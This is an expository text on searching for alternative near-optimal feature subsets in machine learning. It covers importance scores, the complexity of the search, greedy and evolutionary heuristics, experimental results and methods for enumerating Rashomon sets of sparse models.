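With permutation importance as the objective, a search for single features picks $X_1$ first and then $X_3$, although $X_2$ predicts nine times as much of the variance as $X_3$. The score is correct for the fitted model, but it is zero for $X_2$, the substitute that the search is supposed to find. With LOCO, the search picks $X_3$ even before $X_1$, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are copies and each makes the other redundant. With Shapley values, the search picks the right single features. For subsets of two, however, it picks $\{X_1,X_2\}$, with a total of 9, over $\{X_1,X_3\}$, with 5.5, although only $\{X_1,X_3\}$ predicts the target perfectly.

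*Feature Importance* (2023) finds that correlation distorts Shapley values just as it distorts LOCO. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly warns that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant features, which undermines their use in feature selection. A feature that adds nothing to any subset gets a Shapley value of zero, so this objection applies to features like $X_2$, which add nothing once the others are present but still receive some importance.

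An analyst can avoid these errors by computing each $q_j$ independently of the other features, but then the objective again leaves out redundancy. No fixed list of per-feature scores can be right for every subset, because what a feature adds depends on the other features in the subset.

### How hard the search is

With 30 features and $k=5$, an exhaustive sequential search for three subsets examines at most 142,506 candidates in each of its three steps, while a simultaneous one has to consider about 480 trillion groups of three subsets. For fixed $k$ and $a$, the number of candidates grows polynomially with the number of features $n$, as $n^k$ in each step of the sequential search and as $n^{k(a+1)}$ in the simultaneous search.

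Bach proves that the simultaneous problem is NP-hard in general, so no algorithm can solve every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof uses min-aggregation and univariate scores, so the problem is hard even when the features don't interact. With $\tau=1$ and every feature assigned to a subset, the solver has to divide the features so that the weakest subset is as good as possible. This is the same as dividing a list of numbers into groups with nearly equal sums, which is NP-complete even for two groups. Sixty features can be split into two subsets of 30 in about 59 million billion ways.

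Allowing some overlap does not make the problem easier. To show this, Bach takes an instance without overlap, adds one feature whose score exceeds the sum of all the others, raises $k$ by one, and lets any two subsets share one feature. Every subset in the best solution must then contain the new feature, which uses up the permitted overlap. The other features in the subsets must therefore form the best solution to the original problem. A fast method for overlapping subsets would thus also solve the problem without overlap quickly.

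By contrast, with univariate scores, sum-aggregation and no overlap, the problem takes only $O(n\log n)$ time, about as long as sorting the features by score. Each feature can appear only once, so the total score depends only on which features appear. An optimal solution therefore consists of the $(a+1)k$ highest-scoring features, distributed among the subsets in any way. In sequential search, the $k$ highest-scoring features go into the first subset, the next $k$ into the second, and so on. Bach leaves open how hard sum-aggregation is when subsets may overlap, even for sequential search.

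When there are many features, an analyst using univariate scores can also discard all but the top $(a+1)k$ before the search. If a solution uses a feature outside this group, at least one feature in the group must be unused, and replacing the outside feature with the unused one cannot lower the quality or increase the overlap. For three subsets of ten from 5,852 genes, the solver needs to consider only 30 genes.

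NP-hardness describes the worst case, and the problem can be much easier on particular datasets. The solver finished within its time limit for 84% of the subsets in Bach's experiments.

### Near-copies with different names

The Dice dissimilarity compares only the names of the selected features, not their values. An alternative that replaces every feature with a near-copy therefore has the maximum dissimilarity of 1. Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, give an example from breast-cancer data. One subset contains the genes H3F3A and IL1RN, and another contains EIF5B and IAPP. The subsets have no gene in common, but the correlation is 0.974 between H3F3A and EIF5B and 0.994 between IL1RN and IAPP. They contain almost the same information and predict almost the same outcomes.

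Objectives that penalize redundancy make this more likely. They keep near-copies of a feature out of the same subset, which leaves the unused copy as a good candidate for the next subset. In the diagnosis example, {area, smoothness} counts as entirely different from {radius, texture}, even though area was chosen because it carries nearly the same information as radius.

Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, deal with the same problem in a related task, measuring how consistently a method selects the same features from different samples. Their measures treat two features as exchangeable if their similarity reaches a threshold θ. An analyst could adapt this idea to the sequential search. Let $c_j$ be 1 if feature $j$ is in the existing subset or is similar enough to one of its members, and 0 otherwise. The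 constraint

$$\sum_j c_j\,s_j\le(1-\tau)\,k$$

is still linear, because the $c_j$ are fixed before the search begins. With θ = 0.9 and τ = 1, it rules out {area, smoothness} as an alternative to {radius, texture}, and no other pair of the four features qualifies either.

This simple count can exaggerate the similarity. If the old subset is {radius, texture, smoothness} and the new one is {perimeter, area, symmetry}, the count is two because perimeter and area both resemble radius. But only one old feature, radius, has a replacement. Bommert and Rahnenführer therefore recommend measures that limit this double counting, for example by pairing each feature with at most one feature from the other subset.

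Comparing features pair by pair can also miss subsets that are equivalent only as a whole. In the earlier household example, saving is income minus spending, so {income, spending} and {saving, spending} contain the same information even if income and saving are only weakly correlated. Bommert and Rahnenführer do not cover these cases. Zhang and colleagues do so for linear models by comparing all the predictions that each subset can produce. Their similarity score equals the squared correlation when each subset has one feature, and its maximum is $k$ for two subsets of $k$ features. The two household subsets score 2 out of 2. The gene subsets would score about 1.94 out of 2 if the only correlations among the four genes were the two given above.

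This score is not a linear function of the choices $s_j$, so it cannot be used directly in an integer linear program. Bach notes that a new dissimilarity measure has to suit the search method. The score also does not take the target into account. In the coin-flip example, features $A$ and $B$ have a correlation of 0.2 and a similarity of only 0.04, yet each provides the same information about the outcome.

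Whether near-copies should count as alternatives depends on what the user wants them for. If a hospital cannot afford one blood test, another that gives nearly the same reading is a useful substitute, so comparing subsets by feature name is appropriate. But a physicist looking for a second hypothesis gains nothing from replacing a radius with a diameter.

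## Finding different subsets with heuristics, and how they compare with a solver

A solver can prove that no better subsets exist, but the proof can take a long time, and the solver needs a quality score with a suitable formula. Heuristics offer no such proof, but they can save time or work with other scores. Bach proposes two very fast heuristics for univariate scores and a third for wrappers, which score a subset by training a model on it. Researchers in evolutionary computation have developed other heuristics that improve a collection of subsets at once.

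### Greedy Replacement

Greedy Replacement is a sequential search for objectives that add up one fixed score per feature. It keeps the highest-scoring features in every subset and replaces the rest:

1. Sort the features from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Put the top $m=\lfloor(1-\tau)k\rfloor$ features in every subset. This is the largest number that two subsets may share.
3. Fill the remaining $k-m$ places in the first subset with the next features in the order.
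4. Fill the remaining places in each alternative with the best features that no earlier subset contains.
5. Stop after $a$ alternatives, or when too few unused features remain.

With ten features, $k=5$ and $\tau=0.4$, two subsets can share at most three features. The first subset contains the features ranked 1 to 5. The first alternative contains 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the second contains 1, 2, 3, 8 and 9. Only one unused feature is left, so the search stops.

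If the user wants a single alternative, this procedure gives the same quality as an exact sequential search. The best alternative keeps as many of the top features as the limit allows and adds the best unused ones, as Greedy Replacement does. With two alternatives, it can already do worse. Bach shows this with six features that score 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1, where $k=2$, $a=2$ and $\tau=0.5$, so two subsets may share one feature:

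| Search | Subsets | Qualities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | {9, 8}, {9, 7}, {8, 7} | 17, 16, 15 | 48 |
| Greedy Replacement | {9, 8}, {9, 7}, {9, 3} | 17, 16, 12 | 45 |

Greedy Replacement puts the feature that scores 9 in every subset. Any two subsets then share that feature, so all their other features must differ, and the third subset has to use the feature that scores 3. In the exact solution, each pair of subsets shares a different feature, so one subset can combine the features that score 8 and 7.

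For the same reason, Greedy Replacement can run out of features while valid alternatives still exist. Suppose there are 15 features, $k=5$, and any two subsets may share at most one feature. The heuristic uses five features for the first subset and four new ones for each alternative, so it stops after two alternatives, with three subsets in total. But six subsets are possible. They form 15 pairs, so we can assign a different feature to each pair and include it in both subsets of that pair. Each subset then has five features, one for each of the other subsets, and any two subsets share exactly one.

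Greedy Replacement keeps some features in every subset by design, so unlike strongly relevant features, they are not necessarily required for the task. In the example, the feature that scores 9 appears in all three greedy subsets, yet the pair {8, 7}, which omits it, has 88% of the quality of the best pair.

### How much quality Greedy Replacement can lose

Bach proves a lower limit on the quality of the greedy subsets, provided that no score is negative and that there are enough features for all the alternatives. Let the sorted scores be $q_1\ge q_2\ge\dots\ge q_n\ge 0$. No subset of $k$ features can have a higher quality than

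$$Q^*=q_1+q_2+\dots+q_k .$$

The top $m$ features are the best of these $k$, so their average score is at least as high as the average of all $k$. Multiplying by $m$ gives

$$q_1+\dots+q_m\;\ge\;\frac{m}{k}\,Q^* .$$

Every greedy subset contains the top $m$ features, and its other features cannot lower the sum. Each subset therefore reaches at least the fraction

$$\frac{m}{k}=\frac{\lfloor(1-\tau)k\rfloor}{k}$$

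of $Q^*$. Exact search cannot give any subset more than $Q^*$ either, so the same fraction applies to the total quality and to the quality of the worst subset.

With $k=5$, the guarantee is 80% at $\tau=0.2$, 60% at 0.4, 40% at 0.6 and 20% at 0.8. Actual results can be much better than the guarantee. In the example with $k=2$, the guarantee is 50%, but the greedy total is 94% of the exact one, and the worst greedy subset is 80% as good as the worst exact subset.

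At $\tau=1$ the subsets share no features, so $m$ is zero and the guarantee is vacuous. Greedy Replacement is still exact for sequential search and for simultaneous search with sum-aggregation, because filling the subsets in order of the scores is optimal for those problems. Its worst subset can be poor, however. With the same six features, $k=3$ and one alternative, the greedy subsets are {9, 8, 7} and {3, 2, 1}, with qualities of 24 and 6, whereas {8, 7, 1} and {9, 3, 2} have qualities of 16 and 14.

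The guarantee applies to the sum of the scores, not to prediction quality. Like other univariate methods, Greedy Replacement ignores redundancy and may repeat the same overlapping features in every subset. It cannot use mRMR to avoid this, because under mRMR a feature's contribution depends on which others the subset contains. It also cannot handle extra rules, such as a scientist's requirement that two measurements go together.

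### Greedy Balancing

Greedy Balancing is a simultaneous search that spreads quality more evenly across the subsets. It first puts the same top $m$ features in every subset. It then takes the remaining features in order of their scores and adds each one to whichever unfilled subset has the lowest total score so far.

Take the six features again, with $k=3$, one alternative and $\tau=0.5$. The two subsets may share one feature, so both receive the 9. The other features go as follows:

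| Next feature | Goes to | First subset | Second subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | first (tie) | {9, 8} | {9} |
| 7 | second | {9, 8} | {9, 7} |
| 3 | second | {9, 8} | {9, 7, 3} |
| 2 | first | {9, 8, 2} | {9, 7, 3} |

Greedy Balancing gives two subsets with a quality of 19 each, the best possible result under min-aggregation. Greedy Replacement gives {9, 8, 7} and {9, 3, 2}, with qualities of 24 and 14. The total is 38 for both heuristics because they use the same features the same number of times and only distribute them differently. Greedy Balancing therefore has the same guarantee as Greedy Replacement.

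The two subsets cannot always have equal quality. With $k=4$ and the same threshold, both subsets receive the 9 and the 8. The first then gets the 7, and the second gets the 3 and the 2. The second subset is now full, so the 1 goes to the first, although its total is already higher. The final qualities are 25 and 22.

In the earlier example with $k=2$ and two alternatives, Greedy Balancing returns the same three subsets as Greedy Replacement, because each subset has only one free place. If there are too few features for all the alternatives the user wants, Greedy Balancing returns nothing, while Greedy Replacement returns as many as it can.

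### Greedy Wrapper

For wrapper selection, Bach combines a solver with a local search. The solver only keeps the candidates valid, and a trained model judges their quality. The algorithm, Greedy Wrapper, works as follows in a sequential search:

1. The solver finds any subset that has the right size and differs enough from the existing ones.
2. The algorithm chooses two features and reverses the decision on each, adding it if it was out and removing it if it was in.
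3. The solver finds the valid subset that includes these two changes and otherwise differs as little as possible from the current one.
4. The algorithm trains a model on this candidate. If the model predicts better on validation cases, the candidate becomes the current subset and the search returns to the first pair of features. Otherwise it tries the next pair.
5. The search ends when no pair leads to an improvement, or after a set number of solver calls.

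The third step is needed because the two changes can break the rules. If both features were outside the subset, adding them makes it two features too large, and the solver must remove two others without exceeding the overlap limit.

Changing two features at once helps with features that work only in combination. In the example of two matching coin flips, where IAMB selects neither, Greedy Wrapper can add both in one step and measure the improvement. But the solver doesn't use quality when it repairs a subset, so it may remove two useful features when it could have removed two useless ones. The algorithm also tests only one repaired subset for each pair. The search can therefore stop at a subset that is better than all the nearby candidates it tried but far from the best overall.

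The limit on solver calls, which Bach set at 1,000, also matters. Thirty features form 435 pairs, so the algorithm can try all of them, but with 46 or more features there are over 1,000 pairs, and with 168 there are 14,028. The algorithm goes through the pairs in a fixed order and returns to the start after each improvement, so with 168 features, every pair it tries includes at least one of the first seven. The result can then depend on the order of the columns.

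### Evolutionary searches

In optimization, a problem is multimodal if it has several optima. *Visualizing Multimodality in Combinatorial Search Landscapes* (2025) gives feature selection as an example, because several subsets can perform equally well. Evolutionary algorithms suit such problems because they work on a population of candidates, which can converge to different solutions.

Many of these algorithms have two objectives, a low error rate and a small number of features. One subset dominates another if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. The subsets that no other subset dominates are the best available trade-offs, and their pairs of error rate and size make up the Pareto front. Multimodal multi-objective feature selection looks for several subsets at the same point on the front, with equal size and equal error. *Locating Multiple Equivalent Feature Subsets in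 Feature Selection for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) argues that having several is useful in practice because the features in one may be easier to obtain, or more reliable, than those in another.

Gao, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Multi-Objective Feature Selection Method for Intelligent Rating Models*, use particle swarm optimization to choose features for a model that rates how suitable highway toll stations are for running without staff. Each particle holds one subset, described by choices $x_j$ that are 1 if the subset contains feature $j$ and 0 otherwise. It also has a number $v_j$ for every feature, called a velocity, which it updates in each round:

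$$v_j\;\leftarrow\;\omega v_j+c_1r_1(p_j-x_j)+c_2r_2(g_j-x_j).$$

Here $p$ is a leading subset from the particle's own history, and $g$ is one from a group made up of the particle and its two neighbours. The weights $\omega$, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are fixed, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ are random. The particle's new subset contains feature $j$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-v_j}} .$$

If $p$ and $g$ both contain a feature that the particle's current subset lacks, both differences are positive, so the feature becomes more likely to be selected. A velocity of 0 gives it a 50% chance, and a velocity of 2 gives it 88%.

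After each move, the algorithm trains a random forest on the new subset to measure its error. It then ranks the subsets in each particle's memory by which ones dominate others and how crowded they are. A subset is crowded if others differ from it in only a few features, and the ranking favours uncrowded ones. A good subset can spread only from neighbour to neighbour, so distant particles have time to develop different ones. Gao and colleagues' method found several equivalent subsets for the toll-station data and outperformed two competing algorithms on three measures of search quality.

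A more recent paper, *Feature selection based on multimodal multi-objective particle swarm optimization and prior information*, adds two steps to a particle swarm search. The method adjusts the size of the niches, the groups in which subsets compete, so that the early search explores widely. It also gives each feature a ReliefF score, which is high if the feature tends to differ between similar cases with different outcomes and to agree between similar cases with the same outcome. The search uses these scores to add important features it has not selected and to keep essential ones. On 14 datasets, the method found multiple equivalent subsets. On the datasets with many features, its subsets were smaller than those of five other multimodal algorithms, without a loss of accuracy.

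The number of equivalent subsets an algorithm finds is hard to interpret. In an independent comparison, *A Performance Investigation of Multimodal Multiobjective Optimization Algorithms*, Chen and Jiang (2024) ran seven algorithms on eight datasets with 7 to 617 features. Each algorithm could test 20,000 subsets per run, and they averaged the results of 21 runs. The average number of additional equivalent subsets was zero in 38 of the 56 combinations of algorithm and dataset, and the highest average was six.

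Chen and Jiang count only exact ties, so these low numbers do not mean that the datasets had few near-optimal subsets. With thousands of cases, a single extra mistake can break a tie, even though any reasonable tolerance ε would allow it. Exact ties can easily arise by chance when there are few cases. On the smallest dataset, which has 101 cases, four of the seven algorithms found an average of four or five additional subsets.

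Subsets that tie with one another can still be worse than the best ones other algorithms find. On a dataset with 2,000 cases and 240 features, Omni-optimizer, an algorithm from 2005, found the most equivalent subsets of the seven algorithms compared, but it also reached the worst trade-off between error and subset size.

Equivalent subsets may also be very similar. In Chen and Jiang's illustration, two three-feature subsets differ in only one feature. These algorithms encourage variety, but they have no parameter like τ that lets a user require a minimum difference.

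### An experiment on 30 datasets

Bach compared solver-based search with the three greedy heuristics on 30 binary-classification datasets, including the breast-cancer data. The datasets have 106 to 9,822 cases and 15 to 168 features, so the results may not carry over to data with thousands of genes.

Bach tested five selection methods: a univariate filter based on mutual information, mRMR, FCBF, Greedy Wrapper, and Model Gain, Bach's name for the univariate objective with tree gain as the scores. The experiment searched for subsets of five and ten features, using every value of τ that makes a difference at those sizes. The limit was ten alternatives for sequential search and five for simultaneous search.

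Bach used five-fold cross-validation with decision trees and kept the test cases out of both the subset search and the training. Bach measured prediction quality by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing. The first subsets, which did not yet have to differ from any others, had a mean test MCC of 0.53 for Model Gain and Greedy Wrapper, 0.47 for mutual information, 0.46 for mRMR and 0.43 for FCBF. Using ten features instead of five made little difference to the predictions for most methods.

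The low score for mRMR shows that penalizing redundancy does not always help, as Guyon and Elisseeff's example of two noisy measurements would suggest.

### Search times

With $k=5$ and one to five alternatives, the mean search times in seconds were:

| Selection method | Greedy heuristics | Sequential | Simultaneous (min) | Simultaneous (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Gain | under 0.001 | 0.03 | 30.38 | 19.08 |
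| Mutual information | under 0.001 | 0.03 | 47.39 | 24.56 |
| FCBF | – | 0.22 | 11.41 | 12.62 |
| mRMR | – | 33.59 | 156.00 | 189.25 |
| Greedy Wrapper | – | 52.62 | 68.39 | 70.36 |

Greedy Replacement and Greedy Balancing never took more than a millisecond, but they work only with the two univariate objectives. For those objectives, sequential search with a solver takes a few hundredths of a second, so Greedy Replacement saves very little time. Greedy Balancing saves more because the simultaneous search it replaces is much slower.

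The mean of 19.08 seconds for Model Gain is not typical of any number of alternatives. The time rises steeply as the user asks for more:

| Alternatives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time, Model Gain, simultaneous (sum) | 0.02 s | 0.08 s | 0.27 s | 3.47 s | 91.58 s |

The searches for five alternatives account for 96% of the total. A user who wants two or three can run a simultaneous search in well under a second.

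For mRMR, the times are a poor guide to how long an exact search would take, because Bach stopped the solver after 60 seconds per subset, or 360 seconds for a search with five alternatives. The mean time for five alternatives was 318 seconds, close to this limit. Of the simultaneous mRMR searches with sum-aggregation, 67% ended with a valid solution that the solver had not proved optimal.

### Failures to find a valid subset

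With Model Gain and $k=5$, the greedy heuristics failed to return a valid subset in 9.2% of cases, compared with 4.9% for sequential search with a solver and 4.7% for simultaneous search. In this setting, whenever the solver returned nothing, it had proved that no subset satisfied the constraints. The heuristics cannot prove this and stop when they run out of unused features, as in the example with 15 features. Nearly half of their failures therefore occurred where a valid solution existed.

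A sequential search can also reach a dead end that a simultaneous search avoids, because its earlier subsets limit what the later ones can contain. This probably explains the small difference between 4.9% and 4.7%.

The failure rates depend heavily on the settings. Over all of Bach's solver-based searches, including those with ten features per subset and up to ten alternatives, 18% of the Model Gain subsets were impossible to find. FCBF also forbids certain pairs of features, and 89% of its subsets were impossible to find.

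### How good the alternatives were

On the training data, the Model Gain objective fell most between the first subset and the first alternative, and fell less between later alternatives. The first subset contains the highest-scoring features, and every alternative must leave some of them out. After that, the search mostly swaps features with middling scores for others like them. The drop was larger when τ was higher, and at $\tau=0.1$, where only one feature in ten has to change, the objective barely fell.

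Greedy Replacement and the exact sequential search had the same mean quality for one alternative, and the gap between them grew with the number of alternatives. As τ increased, the gap first widened and then narrowed to zero at $\tau=1$. This fits the theory, since Greedy Replacement is exact for one alternative and for $\tau=1$.

Simultaneous search rarely achieved the higher average quality that it should in theory, partly because the solver sometimes ran out of time. Min-aggregation made the subsets more equal on the training objective, and Greedy Balancing made them almost as equal. The search method mattered much less on test data, where the subsets differed in quality for other reasons, such as overfitting.

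Prediction quality on test data varied little with the number of alternatives or with τ, even though the objective value fell. Bach found only a weak to moderate correlation between the selection objectives and the MCC. An alternative with a much lower objective value may therefore predict about as well as the first subset.

Dependence among features can produce this mismatch. Tree gain, like permutation importance, can be zero for a duplicate feature that the fitted model doesn't use, so Model Gain may give a low score to a subset that predicts just as well, or miss it altogether.

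Greedy Wrapper scores subsets by their predictions and so avoids this problem, but has to rely on small validation samples. Bach set aside a fifth of the training cases for validation. In the smallest dataset, that leaves about 17 cases for comparing hundreds of candidate subsets, so the top-scoring subset may be there by chance.

### What the averages hide

Bach compares predictions across alternatives on a scale that makes losses look small. Bach rescales the MCC, which ranges from −1 to 1, to run from 0 to 1, then divides it by the highest value in the same search. Suppose the best subset has an MCC of 0.53, which becomes 0.765. An alternative that does no better than guessing has an MCC of 0, which becomes 0.5, or 65% of the best score. An alternative with an MCC of 0.43 gets 93% of the best score, although its MCC is 19% lower. A nearly flat line on this scale can therefore include losses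 that a user would care about.

Averages over datasets have another problem, because datasets with fewer features run out of valid subsets sooner. With $k=10$ and $\tau=1$, one alternative requires 20 features and two require 30. Of the 30 datasets, 27 have enough features for one alternative, but only 13 have enough for two. If the analyst leaves out the impossible cases, the averages for the first and second alternatives cover different groups of datasets.

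The average can even rise as a result. Suppose quality is measured relative to the first subset. A large dataset has two alternatives, each with a quality of 0.95, and a small dataset has only one, with a quality of 0.60. The mean is then 0.775 for the first alternative and 0.95 for the second, although the second alternative is no better than the first in the large dataset. Bach observed such a rise in the Model Gain results at $\tau=0.9$.

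The omission tends to favour the later alternatives, because in this experiment datasets with more features generally lost less quality. Bach therefore also reports averages that count an impossible subset as zero, and these fall much more steeply. But these averages don't distinguish between learning that no valid alternative exists and receiving a useless one, which are different outcomes for a user.

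The comparison of the greedy heuristics with the solver similarly leaves out settings in which any search method found no valid subset for some number of alternatives. The heuristics' good average quality therefore applies only to settings where they did not run out of features.

A mean loss can also be unlike the loss in any single dataset. Three of the 30 datasets simulate epistasis, in which genes influence an outcome in combination. If two of 20 features predict the outcome only when a model has both, an alternative subset that lacks either one can do no better than guessing. In a dataset where many features are near-copies of each other, an entirely different subset may predict just as well as the first. Averaging these two results would lead users to expect a moderate loss.

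## Listing near-optimal sparse models

For some simple classes of model, an algorithm can list every model within the tolerance, so users can count the good subsets in their own data. They can't get this count from averages over 30 datasets. The models have to be sparse, meaning they use few features or have few parts, because there are far too many larger models to list.

### From models to feature subsets

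Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, define the Rashomon set of a model class $\mathcal F$ with an objective that adds a penalty for size to the loss:

$$\mathrm{Obj}(f)=\hat L(f)+\lambda\cdot\mathrm{size}(f),$$

$$\mathcal R_\varepsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F:\ \mathrm{Obj}(f)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{Obj}(f_{\text{ref}})\}.$$

Here $\hat L$ is the loss on the training cases, λ is the penalty for each extra part, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model with the lowest objective. The definition at the start used the expected loss on new cases, which nobody can compute exactly. A listed model is known to be near-optimal only on the training data, so the analyst still has to test it on held-out cases.

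Each model uses one subset of the features, and different models can use the same subset. Suppose a disease is present exactly when one of two tests is positive and the other negative. A decision tree can split on either test first and make the same predictions. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025), in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*, note that with ten binary features and a depth limit of four, the Rashomon set can exceed $10^{12}$ trees. Ten features have only 1,024 subsets, so a set of that size averages nearly a billion trees per subset.

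A single feature subset can have infinitely many near-optimal linear models, because a tiny change in a coefficient hardly affects the loss. Liu and Lodi (2026), in *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches*, therefore list the subsets themselves. They score each subset $S$ by $v(S)$, the lowest objective value that any model using only its features can reach, and keep $S$ if $v(S)$ is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the lowest score for any subset of the permitted size.

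### Discarding subsets without fitting them

Bach's solver finds the best subset by branch and bound. It repeatedly splits the candidates by whether they include a certain feature, and discards any branch that cannot contain a better subset than the best found so far. To find the whole Rashomon set, the search instead discards a branch only if a lower bound on the loss of its subsets exceeds the tolerance.

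In linear regression, adding a feature never raises the squared error on the training data. The error of a model with every feature the branch still allows is therefore a lower limit for all the subsets in that branch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst wants two of four features and the errors are:

| Features | Squared error |
|---|---|
| radius, texture | 10.8 |
| area, texture | 11.0 |
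| radius, smoothness | 14.5 |
| area, smoothness | 14.6 |
| radius, area | 14.8 |
| texture, smoothness | 16.0 |

With a relative tolerance of 5%, the limit is 11.34. Suppose the search has already found {radius, texture}, which has an error of 10.8, and that radius, area and smoothness together have an error of 14.0. No pair without texture can then have an error below 14.0, so the search discards all three such pairs without fitting them. Next it checks the pairs without radius. If area, texture and smoothness together have an error of 10.9, an ordinary search would stop there, because 10.9 is worse than 10.8. The search for the Rashomon set continues because 10.9 is below the limit, and it finds {area, texture}.

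The idea goes back at least to *Regressions by Leaps and Bounds* (Furnival and Wilson, 1974), which describes an algorithm that finds the best regressions without examining every subset, cutting the number of operations by several orders of magnitude. A routine in the IMSL software library uses this algorithm to return several good regressions of each size, so software for listing competing subsets is not new.

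### Excluding a subset already found

If a solver returns only one solution, an analyst can run it repeatedly and forbid each subset it has already found. Trapp and Konrad, in *Finding Diverse Optima and Near-Optima to Binary Integer Programs*, do this with a constraint that Balas and Jeroslow published in 1972. If $s'$ describes the old subset and $s$ the new one, the constraint is

$$\sum_{j:\,s'_j=0}s_j+\sum_{j:\,s'_j=1}(1-s_j)\;\ge\;1 .$$

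The left-hand side counts the features on which the two subsets disagree, so the constraint rules out only the old subset. If all subsets have $k$ features, this is equivalent to requiring that the new subset share at most $k-1$ features with the old one. This is Bach's limit on shared features with the smallest useful threshold, $\tau=1/k$.

In the example, the solver first returns {radius, texture}. With that pair forbidden, it returns {area, texture}. With both forbidden, it returns {radius, smoothness}. The error of this third pair, 14.5, exceeds the limit, so the list of two is complete. Each new subset requires another run and another constraint, so for long lists, collecting all the subsets in one search makes more sense.

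The next-best subset is often a small variation on the last, so Trapp and Konrad also maximize the number of changed choices divided by the loss of quality. In the earlier example, six features score 9, 8, 7, 3, 2 and 1, and the first subset is {9, 8, 7}. Replacing one feature changes two choices, since one feature leaves and another enters, and lowers the total score by at least 4, so the ratio is at most 2/4. Replacing two features gives at most 4/10 and replacing all three gives 6/18, so the method picks {9, 8, 3}. The user doesn't have to set a tolerance, but the result isn't guaranteed to be near-optimal.

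### Sparse linear models

Liu and Lodi apply branch and bound to generalized linear models, a class that includes linear and logistic regression, with at most $k$ non-zero coefficients. Their method computes the lower limits for thousands of branches at once on a graphics processor (GPU). It stores every subset within the tolerance of the best one found so far. When it finds a better subset, it removes any that no longer qualify. The user can also ask for only the best $N$ subsets.

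The method was tested on simulated data with 1,000 cases and 1,000 features. Neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.9, which is multiplied by 0.9 with each further step. The binary target depends on ten features (numbers 100, 200, ..., 1,000), each with a coefficient of 1. There are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ subsets of ten features. The method found the best one and proved it optimal in about eight minutes, after examining 742,719 branches. An earlier GPU method that handles one branch at a time had not finished after three hours. Listing the near-optimal subsets takes longer than finding the best one, because the looser limit discards fewer branches.

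With a tolerance of 10% and a maximum of 1,000 saved subsets, nearly all the features that appeared most often were true ones. The main exception was feature 599, which appeared in place of 600. The two had similar importance scores, and Liu and Lodi consider them nearly interchangeable.

Features 599 and 600 are not quite interchangeable in the whole population. All the features are jointly normal and none is an exact combination of the others, so the ten true features form the only Markov boundary. But 599 shares 81% of its variance with 600, and 600 is only one of ten equally strong signals. Replacing 600 with 599 therefore loses about 2% of the variance of the combined signals, which is easy to miss with 1,000 cases.

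### Sparse decision trees

*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of about $8.4\times10^{18}$ possible decision trees of depth 4 with 20 binary features. Xin and colleagues' algorithm, TreeFARMS, was the first to list the complete Rashomon set for such trees. Its objective is the share of misclassified cases plus λ for each leaf (an end point of the tree that gives a prediction).

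TreeFARMS builds trees piece by piece. In a partly built tree, the errors in the finished leaves are certain, and at best the rest of the tree adds none. These errors plus the penalty for the leaves therefore give a lower bound on the loss of any tree that could grow from this one. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm discards all of those trees. It can raise the bound when cases have identical features but different outcomes. For example, if ten patients have the same measurements, and three cases are benign and seven malignant, any tree must misclassify at least three.

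The algorithm also stores subtrees instead of writing out every tree. If a split has 1,000 acceptable subtrees on each side, the algorithm can represent up to a million trees by storing 2,000 subtrees.

On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, with λ = 0.01 and a tolerance of 10%, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees at random found 488 distinct ones, and methods that fit trees to many random parts of the data found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were outside the tolerance. Resampling can therefore miss almost all near-optimal models. For COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending, a tolerance of 15% and λ = 0.005 gave $10^{12}$ trees. Xin and colleagues recommend drawing a random sample when the set is too large for memory.

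SORTD, a later algorithm by Arslan and colleagues, was up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS in tests on 30 datasets. It lists trees from best to worst, so a user can stop after the best 100 or 10,000 without choosing a tolerance in advance.

PRAXIS, an algorithm by Heile and colleagues, does not guarantee a complete list, but in practice it usually finds nearly all the models. To judge a split, it quickly builds one good tree on each side and discards the split if the two together exceed the limit. It can therefore miss models when a better pair of trees would have met the limit. Its running time is at most a polynomial multiple of the number of trees in the Rashomon set, whereas the exact algorithms can take exponential time per tree in the worst case.

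These three algorithms need yes-or-no features, so analysts must first turn a measurement such as area into questions like "is the area above 500?". *ArborEnum* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) removes this step. Moving a threshold past ten cases changes the number of errors by at most ten, so if the best tree with a certain threshold exceeds the limit by ten, the algorithm can skip every threshold separated from it by fewer than ten cases. On bicycle-hire data with every possible threshold, the exact version took 23 minutes and an approximate version took eight seconds, compared with 24 hours for SORTD.

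### Rule sets

*Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis, 2024) studies models made of if-then rules. A rule set predicts 1 for a case if at least one of its rules applies, and 0 otherwise. The objective is the error rate plus a penalty of λ for each rule. Adding a rule cannot undo a false positive, so the share of cases that are already false positives, plus the penalty for the rules so far, is a lower bound on the objective of every larger rule set that starts with the same rules.

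An exact search over 30 candidate rules for a credit-scoring dataset found 2,807 rule sets in 0.07 seconds. The same search took almost nine hours when it didn't discard any branches.

The count is useful for testing speed, but it doesn't measure how many good models there are. Ciaperoni and colleagues set λ to 0.1 and accepted any model with an objective up to 0.8. A model with no rules predicts 0 for everyone and has an objective of about 0.44 on these data. Their limit is therefore at least 80% above the best objective, high enough to include a single rule that is wrong 70% of the time.

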